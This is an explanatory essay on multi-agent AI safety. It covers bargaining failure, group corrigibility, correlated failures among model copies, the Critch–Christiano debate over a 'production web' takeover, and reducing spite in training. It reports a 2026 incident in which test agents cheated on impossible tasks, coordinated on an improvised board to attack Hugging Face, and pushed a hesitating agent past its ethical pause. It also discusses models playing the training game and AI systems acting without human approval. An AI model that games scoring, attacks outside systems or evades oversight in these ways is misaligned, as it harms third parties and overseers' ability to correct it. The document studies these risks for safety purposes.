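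Mild spite wouldn't start a war in this example, but it means a smaller misjudgment of the odds could. A taste for risk also makes fighting more attractive. An unforgiving agent, in Clifton's sense, would rather punish its opponent forever than accept any settlement other than the one it prefers. Two such agents with different preferred settlements would behave like drivers without steering wheels, even though neither chose to throw the wheel away. In the most extreme case, where an agent wants only to harm the other, there is no deal that both would prefer to fighting, so there is no bargaining failure to explain. Clifton considers such extremes quite unlikely.

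CLR suspects that training could still produce milder versions. If developers select agents by how far they beat their opponents, a 45–20 win counts for more than a 50–40 win, and an agent can gain by giving up some of its own score to lower its opponent's. An agent that learns from human choices could also pick up human biases that make conflict more likely, including some that people would reject on reflection.

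### What better information and commitment could remove

Information here means facts that agents can check for themselves.

| Cause of conflict | Would better information remove it? | Would better commitment remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets about strength or resolve | Yes, if revealing them is possible and safe | Partly: a promise not to exploit a secret makes it safer to reveal |
| Shifting power or first-strike advantage | No | Yes |
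| A prize that can't be divided | No | Yes, if both sides accept a lottery |
| Incompatible commitments | Only if each sees the other's commitment before making its own | No, and it could make them more dangerous |
| Different ideas of fairness | No | Not unless they first agree how to settle the disagreement |
| Spite and similar preferences | No | No, though a deal may still be possible if they are mild |

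If rational agents that dislike fighting had perfect information and could make binding commitments, a peaceful equilibrium would always be available to them. They could still fail to reach it, because each might commit to a different peaceful deal. This problem remains however capable the agents become, since each may have to commit before it knows what the others will do. Whether advanced AI systems would become able to prove what they know and make binding commitments soon enough is a separate question.

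Partial progress could make things worse, because an agent whose threats have become more believable may make more of them, and will then have to carry out those that fail. Clifton suggests that agents could add a condition to their commitments, so that if their demands clash, they bargain again under different rules. Safe Pareto improvements, which change how agents bargain without leaving any of them worse off, are a more developed form of this idea. But such a condition is of little use against an opponent that has already committed without one.

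## Group behaviour that testing one agent does not reveal

Bargaining failures require at least two agents that have different goals. Groups of agents can also cause harm without bargaining, even if each agent would pass a safety test on its own.

### Three kinds of failure and seven causes

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by whether the agents have the same goal and whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination happens between agents with the same goal, as when two rescue drones search the same valley and neither searches the next one. Conflict, which includes bargaining failure, happens between agents with different goals. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, as when the pricing programs of rival shops keep prices high together.

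They also name seven risk factors that can lead to these failures, largely regardless of what exactly the agents want:

- Information asymmetries: some agents know things that others don't, which can cause miscoordination, deception or conflict.
- Network effects: a small change in the agents, or in who is in contact with whom, can greatly change what the whole group does.
- Selection pressures: training, or people's choices about which agents to use, can favour bad behaviour.
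- Destabilising dynamics: agents that keep adapting to one another can set off feedback loops that nobody can predict.
- Commitment and trust: agents and people who can't rely on one another's promises miss out on deals that would help them all.
- Emergent agency: a combination of harmless systems can have goals or abilities that none of them has alone.
- Multi-agent security: a system of many agents has weak points, and makes attacks possible, that a single agent doesn't.

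The categories overlap, and Hammond and colleagues don't claim that the list is complete. Secrets and broken promises cause much of their harm in negotiations, and security problems mostly involve attackers. Network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics and emergent agency can arise without either.

How far an error spreads depends partly on how many other agents each agent sends its work to. Suppose every agent in a company sends its work to nine others, and each recipient has a 10% chance of missing an error and repeating it. One faulty report then leads on average to 0.9 more, each of those leads to another 0.9, and so on, for a total of about 10. If every agent sends its work to eleven others instead, each faulty report leads on average to 1.1 more, and the error can keep spreading until there are no new agents for it to reach. Each agent catches 90% of errors in both cases,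 so testing one agent doesn't reveal which network is dangerous. Hammond and colleagues add that the connections may change, so a network that was safe at launch may not stay safe.

Selection can change how a group behaves even if none of its members changes. Suppose a sales agent that slightly misleads customers earns 10% more than an honest one, and businesses copy agents in proportion to their earnings. The ratio of misleading to honest agents then grows by 10% with each round of copying. If one agent in 100 is misleading at the start, misleading agents are the majority after 49 rounds, although no business asked for dishonesty. Hammond and colleagues worry that competition between agents during training can reward bad dispositions in the same way. They also worry about dispositions that agents pick up from human data.

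Rules that are sensible on their own can create a feedback loop when they interact. Suppose one bookseller's agent always charges 1% less than its rival. The rival has a better reputation, so its agent always charges 20% more. Either rule works well against a shop with fixed prices, but together they multiply the price by 0.99 × 1.2, or about 1.19, in every round, so a $20 book costs more than $600 after 20 rounds. The sellers would soon notice an absurd price for a book, but people might notice a similar loop too late if the agents were trading shares or managing an electricity grid.

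Emergent agency is harder to define. The patchwork AGI that Tomašev and colleagues describe is an example of an ability that belongs only to a group. It is less clear when a group has a goal of its own. Together, the two pricing agents behave like a seller determined to make the book unaffordable, though neither agent has that aim. Calling this a goal of the pair is useful only if it predicts what they will do next. It does here, since the price would start climbing again if somebody reset it.

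### Why safe members can form an unsafe group

A property is compositional if a whole must have it whenever all its parts do. Being light enough to cross a bridge isn't compositional, because ten lorries that are each within the limit can be too heavy together. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, where Hammond also works, argues that many safety properties are not compositional either. One of his examples is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which hackers used several agents based on its model Claude. Anthropic's monitoring failed because the harm was visible only in the agents' combined work.

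A more precise argument concerns corrigibility, which is an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) explained why a single agent might have an incentive to keep its off switch. In the version that later work uses, the agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off, and it is uncertain how good the action would be for that person. Suppose it estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average because the person knows the action's true value and will allow it only if it is good, so the agent waits.

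People also make mistakes, so an agent that is confident enough may prefer to act without asking. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) work out how confident it has to be. They describe the agent's beliefs with a bell curve whose mean, μ, is the value it expects from the action and whose standard deviation, σ, is its uncertainty. The number β is larger when the person errs more often. At a β of 2, the person would wrongly approve an action worth −2 about 27% of the time. The agent is willing to wait as long as μ lies between −σ²/(2β) and σ²/(2β). If σ is 4 and β is 2, the upper limit is 16/4 = 4, so an agent that expects 3 from its action waits, while one that expects 5 acts without asking.

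Agrawal and colleagues then let several agents choose at the same time. They call an agent individually corrigible if it would be willing to wait when all the others are switched off. They call a group corrigible if "everyone waits" is a Nash equilibrium and there is no equilibrium in which some agent would rather act or switch off than wait.

Suppose two agents each expect a value of 3 from their own action, and the limit is 4, so both are individually corrigible. If the value of both actions together is the sum of their separate values, the first agent's action adds 3 whether or not the second agent acts. The first agent faces the same choice as it would alone, so it waits. Agrawal and colleagues prove that when values add up like this, individually corrigible agents always form a corrigible group.

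Now suppose the actions help each other, and doing both brings a bonus of 2. If the second agent acts, the first agent's action adds 5, which is over the limit, so the first agent acts too. The second agent has the same reason to act if the first does. Acting without approval is now an equilibrium, although either agent would have waited on its own. Agrawal and colleagues call the reassuring result for simple sums "knife-edge" because other ways of combining the actions can make it fail.

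In this model, human error is at least part of the cause, and rivalry is not, because all the agents and the person get the same payoff. If the person never made a mistake, waiting would never be worse than acting, however the agents' actions combined. Better human judgement would therefore make both the individual agents and the group safer.

Rivalry can have the same effect. Agrawal and colleagues illustrate this with two nations whose AI systems, A and B, both detect a serious threat to undersea cables. The example lies outside their formal model. A's payoff comes first:

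| | B acts | B waits | B switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| A waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| A switches off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If B is off, A gets 5 by waiting for approval and 4 by acting without it, so A is individually corrigible. The same is true of B. But if A expects B to act, A gets 2 by waiting and 3 by acting. The two nations can therefore end up with 3 each, instead of the 6 each they would have had if both systems had waited.

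The definition counts this pair as incorrigible because the bad equilibrium exists, even though a better one exists too. If A thinks B will act with probability *p* and otherwise wait, acting is worth 4 − *p* to A and waiting is worth 6 − 4*p*. Waiting is better unless *p* is above two-thirds. The two systems would have to be very suspicious of each other to end up in the bad equilibrium, much like players in the Stag Hunt. Real AI agents may not calculate expected values, so the result doesn't show how often they would ignore their overseers. But it does show that testing agents one at a time can't guarantee a corrigible group.

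### Copies that fail together

Hammond and colleagues count correlated failure among the network effects. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each has a 0.1% chance of making a serious mistake on any given day. If the mistakes are independent, the company sees about one a day and can deal with them as they come. If the agents are copies of one model and the same rare event confuses all of them, all 1,000 fail at once on one day in 1,000, and none fail on the other days. The average number of mistakes is the same in both cases, and a test of one agent would find the same 0.1% chance.

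Correlation also weakens safeguards in which one agent checks another. If two agents each miss 5% of serious faults and their misses are independent, only 0.25% of serious faults will get past both. If the agents are copies with the same blind spot, the full 5% may get past both. Anderson therefore recommends that a monitor always be a different model from the agents it watches, ideally from a different model family.

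Anderson describes two ways in which many agents could start behaving badly together. They could all meet the same trigger, because many of them work in the same place, such as an AI company's shared store of code. Or bad behaviour could spread from agent to agent. In both cases, a model might look harmless in most situations and still be dangerous in one. He thinks this undermines the common argument that current models are safe because they don't pursue any harmful goal consistently across situations.

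Shared triggers and contagion need different remedies. If every copy has the same fault, a developer can in principle find it by testing one copy in the right situation, and then retrain the model. If the agents pick up bad behaviour from one another, the developer also has to monitor or limit what passes between them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each task was to break into a program through one specified flaw, and OpenAI meant the agents to work separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an independent account of the incident. Two people from METR, which evaluates AI systems,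 and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI to prepare it.

Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw didn't offer a way in. Some agents with these tasks looked for ways to cheat and came across one another. About 1,200 agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

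METR found that most of these agents hoped to learn how OpenAI would score their work so that they could fool the scoring program, which they believed would check how they had found their answers. OpenAI's version didn't check this, and the agents already had a way to get answers that it would have accepted. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack didn't improve their scores.

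The agents used the message board to divide up the work. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments made while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. The agents developed ways to veto a plan or ask others to hold off. Some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk but could teach the others something about the scoring. A lone agent would have little reason to do that, because it can't use what it learns once its run is over.

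METR believes the group reached some milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. METR also found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The agents sometimes overwrote one another's work or ignored requests to stop. Anderson mentions an Anthropic test in which cooperating agents found about as many software flaws as separate agents did with the same amount of computing. The number of agents, rather than their cooperation, may therefore explain part of what the group achieved.

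The agents ran under different conditions from those in which customers use OpenAI's models. OpenAI disclosed in July that the models had "reduced cyber refusals", meaning they were less likely to turn down hacking tasks. It had also switched off certain safeguards so that the test would show what the models could do. OpenAI didn't run its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests either. It estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI later found that running a model with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure during the same test more than a hundredfold.

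People missed chances to stop the agents too. One team at OpenAI saw an agent using an earlier message board in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an alert on June 27 led staff to agents on such a board, and that the staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the system the agents had been using, for security reasons, and happened to erase the board. The people leading the rebuild didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. OpenAI then restarted the tests, and by July 8 the agents had a new board.

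The incident shows what a large group of capable agents did without ordinary safeguards, so we can't infer from it how often agents would do this with them. It can also be used to test whether the group or the individual model was at fault.

### Did the group make its members worse?

Anderson thinks the public evidence suggests that interaction between the agents contributed to the attack. Some agents reasoned that they should continue the attack because their peers were already taking part. OpenAI reports that agents adopted goals from one another, and that some stopped thinking about their own tasks and worked for the "swarm" or "collective". One agent recognised that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent then set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead, and it continued. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four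 hours before the attack began, and found that more than 90% quickly joined in.

The technology newsletter Platformer notes that METR's search found only three to six agents that briefly considered alerting people to hacking, cheating or other unwanted behaviour, and none that did so. This is evidence against any safeguard that relies on agents to report one another.

Another possible explanation is that many copies of one model shared a fault, and that working as a group only allowed it to appear. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a single research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI found that training reinforced cheating by probing the surrounding computer systems, which became more common during a run that contributed to the research model. Unauthorised communication between agents also rose during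 such a run. OpenAI thinks this began because it had trained models to share work with other agents on the same task, and they continued to do so in settings where it was inappropriate.

The agents also rarely gave up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The 1,200 agents were therefore more likely to have already started misbehaving than the tens of thousands in the test as a whole, and they may have followed the others so readily because it gave them an excuse.

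The agents' stated reasons are consistent with this. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and allowed more than one motive for each. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scoring or access to it. Only 25 were acting on an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the collective. These numbers are only a rough guide, because an agent may not write down everything that influences it and METR didn't check the classifications in detail.

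The return of the message board also looks more like a shared fault than the work of a lasting group. Anderson takes it as a sign that rogue groups which survive such setbacks will tend to be the most persistent ones. But the group hadn't survived in any ordinary sense, because OpenAI had erased the old messages and the agents that built the new board belonged to a fresh set of runs. More likely, new copies of the same model had the same inclination and found themselves in the same situation.

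A shared fault doesn't explain everything, however, because some agents read the board, judged the attack clearly unethical and refused to take part. A few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. Copies of a model can evidently behave quite differently depending on what they have read and done so far. What they read includes what other agents write, so the group could still have swayed many undecided agents.

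The evidence seems to fit a combination of the two readings. OpenAI saw the tendency to cheat on impossible tasks grow during training, so each copy probably had it before interacting with any other. The board then let hundreds of agents share discoveries and orders, which turned scattered cheating into a coordinated attack on another company. Fixing the tendency to cheat would have removed most of the reason for the attack. If the agents had been kept apart, many would probably still have cheated, but they would have been much less likely to get so far.

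A direct test would run the same model on the same impossible tasks alone, with peers that cheat, and with peers that refuse to cheat. If lone agents attacked outside systems about as often as agents in a group, the group would have mattered little. METR couldn't run experiments on the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. METR's remit did not include how the behaviour arose in training.

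METR also had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, since it had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Those agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. It didn't catch them lying, but it couldn't rule it out. This is another example of the problem with using copies of a model to check one another.

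Anderson also predicts that rogue groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them, because an agent with an ambitious goal needs more resources and so has more reason to recruit others. In the July incident, agents mostly sought help when they were stuck, which supports the reasoning about recruitment. But the group kept to the modest aim of passing a test, which gives little support to the prediction about ambition. Anderson calls the evidence mixed.

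OpenAI's repairs address both the model and the group. It is changing its training to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, which is single-system alignment. It is also building training exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. Each copy of the model has the tendency to obey a stranger's message, but a developer will see it only if the test includes other agents or convincing imitations of them. Anderson found very few such tests in the safety reports that developers publish with new models. The exceptions were some basic tests of group abilities for Anthropic's Opus 5 and a simulated business competition called Vending-Bench Arena.

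## Whether aligning each system would be enough

Even if developers fixed every fault a single model can have, so that each AI system tried to do what its overseer wanted, arms races and price wars would still happen because overseers want different things. But people have always had such disputes, and use treaties, courts and diplomats to deal with them. A sceptic can therefore say that once each system serves its overseer well, only ordinary human coordination problems remain, and that people will have better advisers to help solve them. The Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't refute this, since two governments with human generals would face the same payoffs.

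Critch and Christiano argued about this at length in 2021.

### The production web

In March 2021 Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a set of stories in which humanity dies out without any single person or machine causing it. Most are versions of what he calls the production web.

The scenario begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing companies use it to build management assistants, which analyze a firm's cash flow and communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can manage their staff directly. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so almost every industry automates its management, sometimes all the way up to the chief executive. The most automated firms negotiate fastest, and they start to trade mainly with one another.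 Together they can supply materials, electricity, buildings and robots, so they no longer need anything from outside. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the workers at most of these firms, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

For a while people do very well. Goods are so cheap that it is hard to convince a court that the companies have harmed anyone. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Each company more or less maximises production in its industry, but its true objective is a mass of numbers that developers tuned for good business results. By the time everyone agrees that these objectives are incompatible with human survival, the factories are too well defended, and too necessary,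 to shut down. The companies gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without.

Critch tells the story several times with different details. In one version, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports. But the companies move to countries with looser rules, which grow rich, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. In the fastest version, factories that build more factories are spreading across the Earth early in the second year.

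The same pressure to produce leads to the same ending each time. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it tends to continue even if one participant is disrupted, and that it matters little who carries out which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else may be easier than persuading one member to stay away. Similarly, Critch thinks that aligning or shutting down one AI system or company may not stop the production web. He wants to reduce competitive pressure and give every agent a strong preference against human extinction, and he considers both arguably necessary.

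### Christiano's reply

Christiano answered in the comments that the companies in the story are misaligned in the ordinary sense. Their shareholders own enormous factories but run out of food and air. An automated chief executive trying to serve them would foresee the disaster, explain it to the board, and put some of the company's resources into keeping people alive. He asked Critch to describe the decisions such an executive would make as its company stopped benefiting humanity. To him, a system that keeps its owner happy day to day while drifting from what the owner really wants is a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent.

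A company that spends money on people has less to invest, so rivals that invest everything will outgrow it, but Christiano thinks this effect is far too weak to force a faithful company to stop. He imagines an economy in which the average owner saves 99% of income and one owner saves only 95%. He estimates that this owner's share of the economy will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. A simple calculation gives an even smaller loss. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income saved, the owner's wealth grows by a factor of 10,000 to the power of 0.95/0.99, or about 6,900, so the owner's share falls by only 31%. In either case, the owner is thousands of times richer than before and can easily afford food and air.

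This calculation assumes that nobody takes the owner's property. Christiano thought war and insecure property rights were the more obvious ways for competition to cause harm. But if they were the concern, he argued, researchers should think about the treaties that people, or aligned machines acting for them, would try to make. He thought it would then matter little whether managers or engineers had been automated first.

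Coordination among reasonably aligned AI systems also seemed to him very similar to coordination among people. He therefore thought that helping existing people and institutions coordinate, and studying the difficulties they already have, was generally more valuable than work on multi-agent reinforcement learning or computational social choice.

Christiano also saw an inconsistency in Critch's argument. Critch had argued that companies would release AI systems only once they were reliable, and that alignment research therefore mainly leads to earlier release. In the production web, however, companies adopt less reliably aligned systems because those systems can do more. If so, research that makes systems easier to align should lead companies to sacrifice less alignment.

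Two other commenters supported him. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, suggested that people with a faithful but uncooperative AI system could ask it to design cooperative ones. Carl Shulman, who also works on AI risk, argued that a few governments could stop the production web. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced over $54 trillion of the world's roughly $130 trillion in output. He said such governments regulate companies and invade small countries for much weaker reasons than avoiding their own imminent death, and that honest AI advisers would warn them in time. He thought that reasonably effective alignment of individual systems would remove a "supermajority" of the risk. This depends on leaders acting on the warning, and Shulman conceded that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though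 he thought they probably wouldn't.

### Critch's answer

Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees, and that competition can gradually reduce it. In his fuller account, the automated chief executive at first meets regularly with the board, which keeps its decisions close to what the board wants. The board then notices that the meetings slow the company down and tells the executive to act without them. The executive may warn that its decisions will get worse. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement. Critch considers the executive highly aligned, because it is obeying an instruction to go faster, and attributes the failure to the bargaining between the boards.

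Christiano called an executive misaligned if it knows that its actions will lead to its owners' deaths and does good things only when they can check, regardless of the number of meetings.

Another commenter thought the two men might be imagining different kinds of meeting. If a small team could correct the executive in a couple of days, then it is only slightly misaligned, and the problem is that competitive pressure keeps the company from taking the time. If correcting it would take much of the effort it took to train it, the misalignment is severe and Christiano's description fits better.

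Critch gave a second explanation, in which the misaligned parties are people. Two cultures, A and B, both have powerful AI and want to preserve human values. A group within A comes to care only about efficiency, and its AI tools do what the group wants. A becomes more productive. B feels threatened and lets a similar group grow, and these groups gradually take over.

Christiano asked why people who want only power would outcompete people who want humanity to flourish but also invest for the future. Critch answered that simple goals are easier to cooperate on, so the production-minded parts of rival cultures may work together better than the cultures as a whole do. Christiano objected that if American widget makers gave their methods to Chinese widget makers, they would lose business to American firms that sold theirs, so competition should select against this kind of cooperation. Critch suggested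 that two monopolies might charge each other less if both gained by it. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the same companies couldn't also agree to keep their owners alive.

Christiano seems to have the stronger argument about the original story, because machines with opaque objectives of their own cause most of the damage in it. The story about the boards is harder to dismiss, because people often do remove a safeguard because a rival has, and a faithful system will carry out the order. But people are then making the harmful choice, and a binding agreement between the companies would prevent it. That is a reason to work on existing institutions, as Christiano recommends.

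### What they agreed on and what they left open

Critch and Christiano agreed that the world would be better if people could reach mutually beneficial deals more often, and that AI might make this easier or harder. They also thought that better cooperation, like better thinking, helps people face problems but brings some future problems closer. Critch denied seeing cooperation itself as the whole problem. He said his view was closer to "Failing to cooperate on alignment is the problem", and that solving it would take skill at both cooperation and alignment. Christiano replied that they broadly agreed.

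Critch and Christiano didn't settle whether coordination among AI systems differs in kind from coordination among people. Critch thought it did, at least in part, and thought Christiano underrated technical inventions that help people cooperate. He mentioned smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically once its conditions are met.

They also disagreed about where a new researcher would do the most good. Critch expected technology companies to work hard on making their systems do what they want, so he would steer newcomers to problems involving many people and many AI systems, though he wasn't asking people like Christiano to leave alignment. Christiano pointed out that few people were working on alignment at the time, that a field can't expand quickly when it suddenly becomes urgent, and that many customers will be satisfied with a system that only appears to be aligned.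 They agreed to leave open how far alignment research hastens the release of new systems, and Critch noted that much of the relevant information about companies' plans is confidential.

In the same discussion, Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that a race to the bottom between two or more cultures causes extinction this century, and at most about a 3% chance that a single power takes over the world. These are personal estimates from 2021, and the first would be much lower if Shulman is right about how governments behave.

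*Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* gives another reason to doubt that faithful service is enough. Faithful systems inherit their overseers' conflicts and may act on them too quickly for any human procedure to settle them. An AI system can't act as judge, because the other side has no reason to accept its rulings, so any settlement has to come from people through democratic procedures. This is a problem if acting quickly brings an advantage. But an overseer who wants time to negotiate can tell a faithful system to wait, so the argument works only if the overseer would lose too much by waiting.

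Developers could also ask AI systems for more than faithful service. Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* proposes giving them some concern for society, including a preference for actions that benefit everyone over actions that leave people worse off overall. Suppose each AI system in the arms race described earlier counts the other government's payoff at 60% of its own government's. If the rival holds back, holding back is now worth −1.6 (previously −1) and building up is worth −1.8 (previously 0). If the rival builds up, holding back is worth −3 and building up is worth −3.2. Holding back is better in either case, so both systems hold back.

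However, a government whose system had this concern while its rival's didn't would end up with −3, so neither government has much reason to go first. Forethought wants AI companies to publish the character they give their systems and make it as verifiable as possible, so that users and regulators can spot special interests disguised as public spirit. Rival governments would need the same kind of proof about each other's systems.

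### When work on conflict adds something

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni gave the dispute a clearer structure in three posts, the last of which was the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022). They asked when technical work aimed specifically at conflict achieves something that general work on alignment and AI capabilities would not.

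The argument concerns unendorsed conflict, which results from decisions that none of the overseers would approve after proper reflection. It leaves out wars that overseers want, because changing an AI system's design does little about an overseer who is determined to fight. The standard is what an overseer would have approved when the system went into use, so if a president comes to favour war after two years of misleading advice from an AI system, the war can still be unendorsed.

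Conflict-specific work can make a difference only if both of these statements are true:

- AI systems will not always avoid costly conflict. Either some of them will not mind it, or systems capable enough to fight may not be capable enough to avoid fighting.
- Intent alignment is either insufficient or unnecessary for reducing unendorsed conflict.

Alignment is "insufficient" if systems that try to do what their overseers want may still get into an unendorsed conflict. It is "unnecessary" if people can make a system less prone to conflict even when they have failed to align it. If neither is true, conflict research has nothing to add, because alignment would prevent every unendorsed conflict that people can prevent, and without alignment they couldn't prevent any.

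The logic is sound, but it gives only necessary conditions. Deciding how much conflict research is worth also requires numerical estimates. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment succeeds, and that the risk of a catastrophic unendorsed conflict is 2% if it succeeds and 10% if it fails. If conflict research halved the risk with aligned systems and cut the risk with misaligned ones by a tenth, it would lower the overall risk from 6% to 5%. If the risk with aligned systems were instead 0.02%, almost all the benefit would come from cases where alignment fails. The posts don't include such estimates. Clifton and his co-authors expect most real disagreement to be about quantities like these, and they accept that alignment research could be the better way to reduce conflict.

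### How faithful systems could start a war nobody wanted

Even Christiano doesn't claim that intent alignment guarantees a good outcome. *Symbiosis not alignment as the goal for liberal democracies* notes that he also wants an AI system to work reliably and to understand what people want. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni start from this gap between intent alignment and a good outcome.

In their analysis, two things must go wrong before intent-aligned systems get into a conflict their overseers would not endorse. First, a system must either lack an ability it needs for cooperation or misunderstand what its overseer wants in a dispute. It might misunderstand, for example, how bad a particular war would be, or how the overseer would want to think through a difficult negotiation. Second, consulting the overseer must fail to prevent the conflict.

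A faithful system should ask its overseer before doing anything irreversible, which is a strong safeguard. If a system made a dangerous mistake in 20% of serious disputes and its overseer missed 10% of such mistakes, 2% of those disputes would end badly, assuming the two failures are independent. Clifton and his co-authors describe three situations that could defeat this safeguard.

Overseers may lock themselves into a type of AI system that can't prove what it knows or make credible promises. Suppose a government rushes to deploy a military system before its rival does and chooses one whose reasoning outsiders can't inspect. Years later, the system can't convince the rival that it isn't preparing an attack. It consults its overseers, but by then fighting may be the best option left, and they may well agree to it. But they wouldn't have approved the design in the first place if they had thought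 it through.

This is the best supported of the three routes, since it relies on the familiar difficulties with secrets and promises and doesn't require the AI system to misunderstand anyone. It is also the hardest to postpone. Clifton and his co-authors agree that researchers should put off questions that aligned AI assistants could answer in time, but an assistant that arrives after the design is fixed can't help choose it. A sceptic could still call this a human mistake about procurement, and Clifton and his co-authors don't show that governments would be unable to replace a bad design once they noticed the problem.

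An AI system might unintentionally corrupt its overseer's preferences. Suppose an assistant that prepares a leader's daily briefing learns that the leader values warnings about a rival country. It supplies more of them, and the leader becomes more hostile. When the assistant later asks whether to carry out a threat, the leader says yes, but would have said no before using the assistant.

Under Christiano's definition, an intent-aligned assistant could have a harmful effect without noticing it, because a system can try to help and still make mistakes. How likely this is depends on how well a capable assistant would understand its own influence. An assistant that noticed the harm and carried on anyway would no longer be clearly intent-aligned, and this example would support ordinary alignment research.

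A catastrophe could leave overseers unable to correct their AI systems. If an attack kills a government or cuts its communications, its AI system has to act on whatever it believes the government wanted. It might believe, for example, that its overseers cared more about punishing an attacker than about limiting the damage. Normally a short conversation would correct that, but the emergency that forces the decision also removes the people who could have caught the mistake. The two failures therefore happen together far more often than the 2% calculation suggests. But this can happen only after a catastrophe, and only if nobody found the misunderstanding beforehand.

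The three cases show that intent alignment doesn't logically rule out unendorsed conflict, but they don't show how often it would happen.

Shulman had answered a similar case in 2021. A commenter described a war between mostly aligned systems that bargain badly and have persuaded their overseers, in good faith, that their threats are safe. Shulman found it hard to believe that leaders would hand over such decisions completely and irreversibly to systems so bad at predicting the result. The commenter replied that leaders might trust a system in war because it had done well at other things, and that competition could discourage them from checking. If leaders did judge their systems correctly, earlier research on how AI systems cooperate might be the reason. Neither had direct evidence, since nobody had yet delegated a war to such a system.

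### Making a misaligned system less spiteful

If alignment fails, people may lose control of the future whatever else they do. Clifton and his co-authors still see a reason to prevent conflict, because a misaligned system that fights others could cause something worse than extinction.

It seems hard to influence a system that has already escaped its developers' intentions. The three authors agree that steering its conduct in detail would be difficult, and doubt, for instance, that one could teach it careful bargaining. They look instead for coarse changes to training that shape a system's goals before it has any reason to hide them.

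A model may at some point understand that it is in training and behave well only to score well, which is known as "playing the training game". By then it will already have picked up a goal, and developers can't predict exactly which one because many goals are compatible with good early scores. They may still be able to predict whether training rewards a model for hurting others.

In one example, developers train two AI systems called SmartVaults side by side and repeatedly keep the one that earns the higher reward. Each system can gain by lowering the other's score, as in the earlier example of agents selected by how far they beat their opponents. Over many rounds, this favours systems that prefer the other to fail, whether or not they report honestly to their owners. Developers can remove this incentive by no longer rewarding the systems competitively, even if they don't know how to make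 either system honest.

Part of the argument is a comparison with human evolution. An observer of early humans could hardly have predicted all the specific things people would come to care about. But people's success depended partly on how others fared, so the observer might have predicted that people would sometimes want to help or harm one another.

The claim that competitive scoring rewards harm to rivals is well reasoned, but it is much less certain that the resulting habit becomes a lasting goal. A model might learn to hinder one particular opponent in one particular game and never do it elsewhere. The paper suggests that a general desire to harm is more likely if a model trains in several environments that all reward spite, because "work out what the other agent wants and prevent it" is simpler than a separate rule for each. The remedy also has to come before the model starts playing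 the training game, and nobody can be sure of noticing when that happens. The paper lists tests on language models as future work.

Removing competition between agents might not be enough either, since a model trained alone still encounters other agents in its training material. One suggestion is to reward considerate behaviour early in training and penalise antisocial behaviour, which could be easy and worth doing. The hope is that considerate behaviour might survive even if the model becomes misaligned.

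*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, considers how reducing spite could backfire. In the earlier dispute over a prize worth 100, mild spite raised the smallest share A would accept from 40 to about 53. A rival that knew the spite was gone could offer A 41 instead of 54. An aligned system that others see as less spiteful might therefore get worse deals from misaligned competitors. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be fairly small, partly because other agents may not know what shaped a system's preferences and so won't adjust their offers much. They think reducing spite is only moderately more likely to do good than harm.

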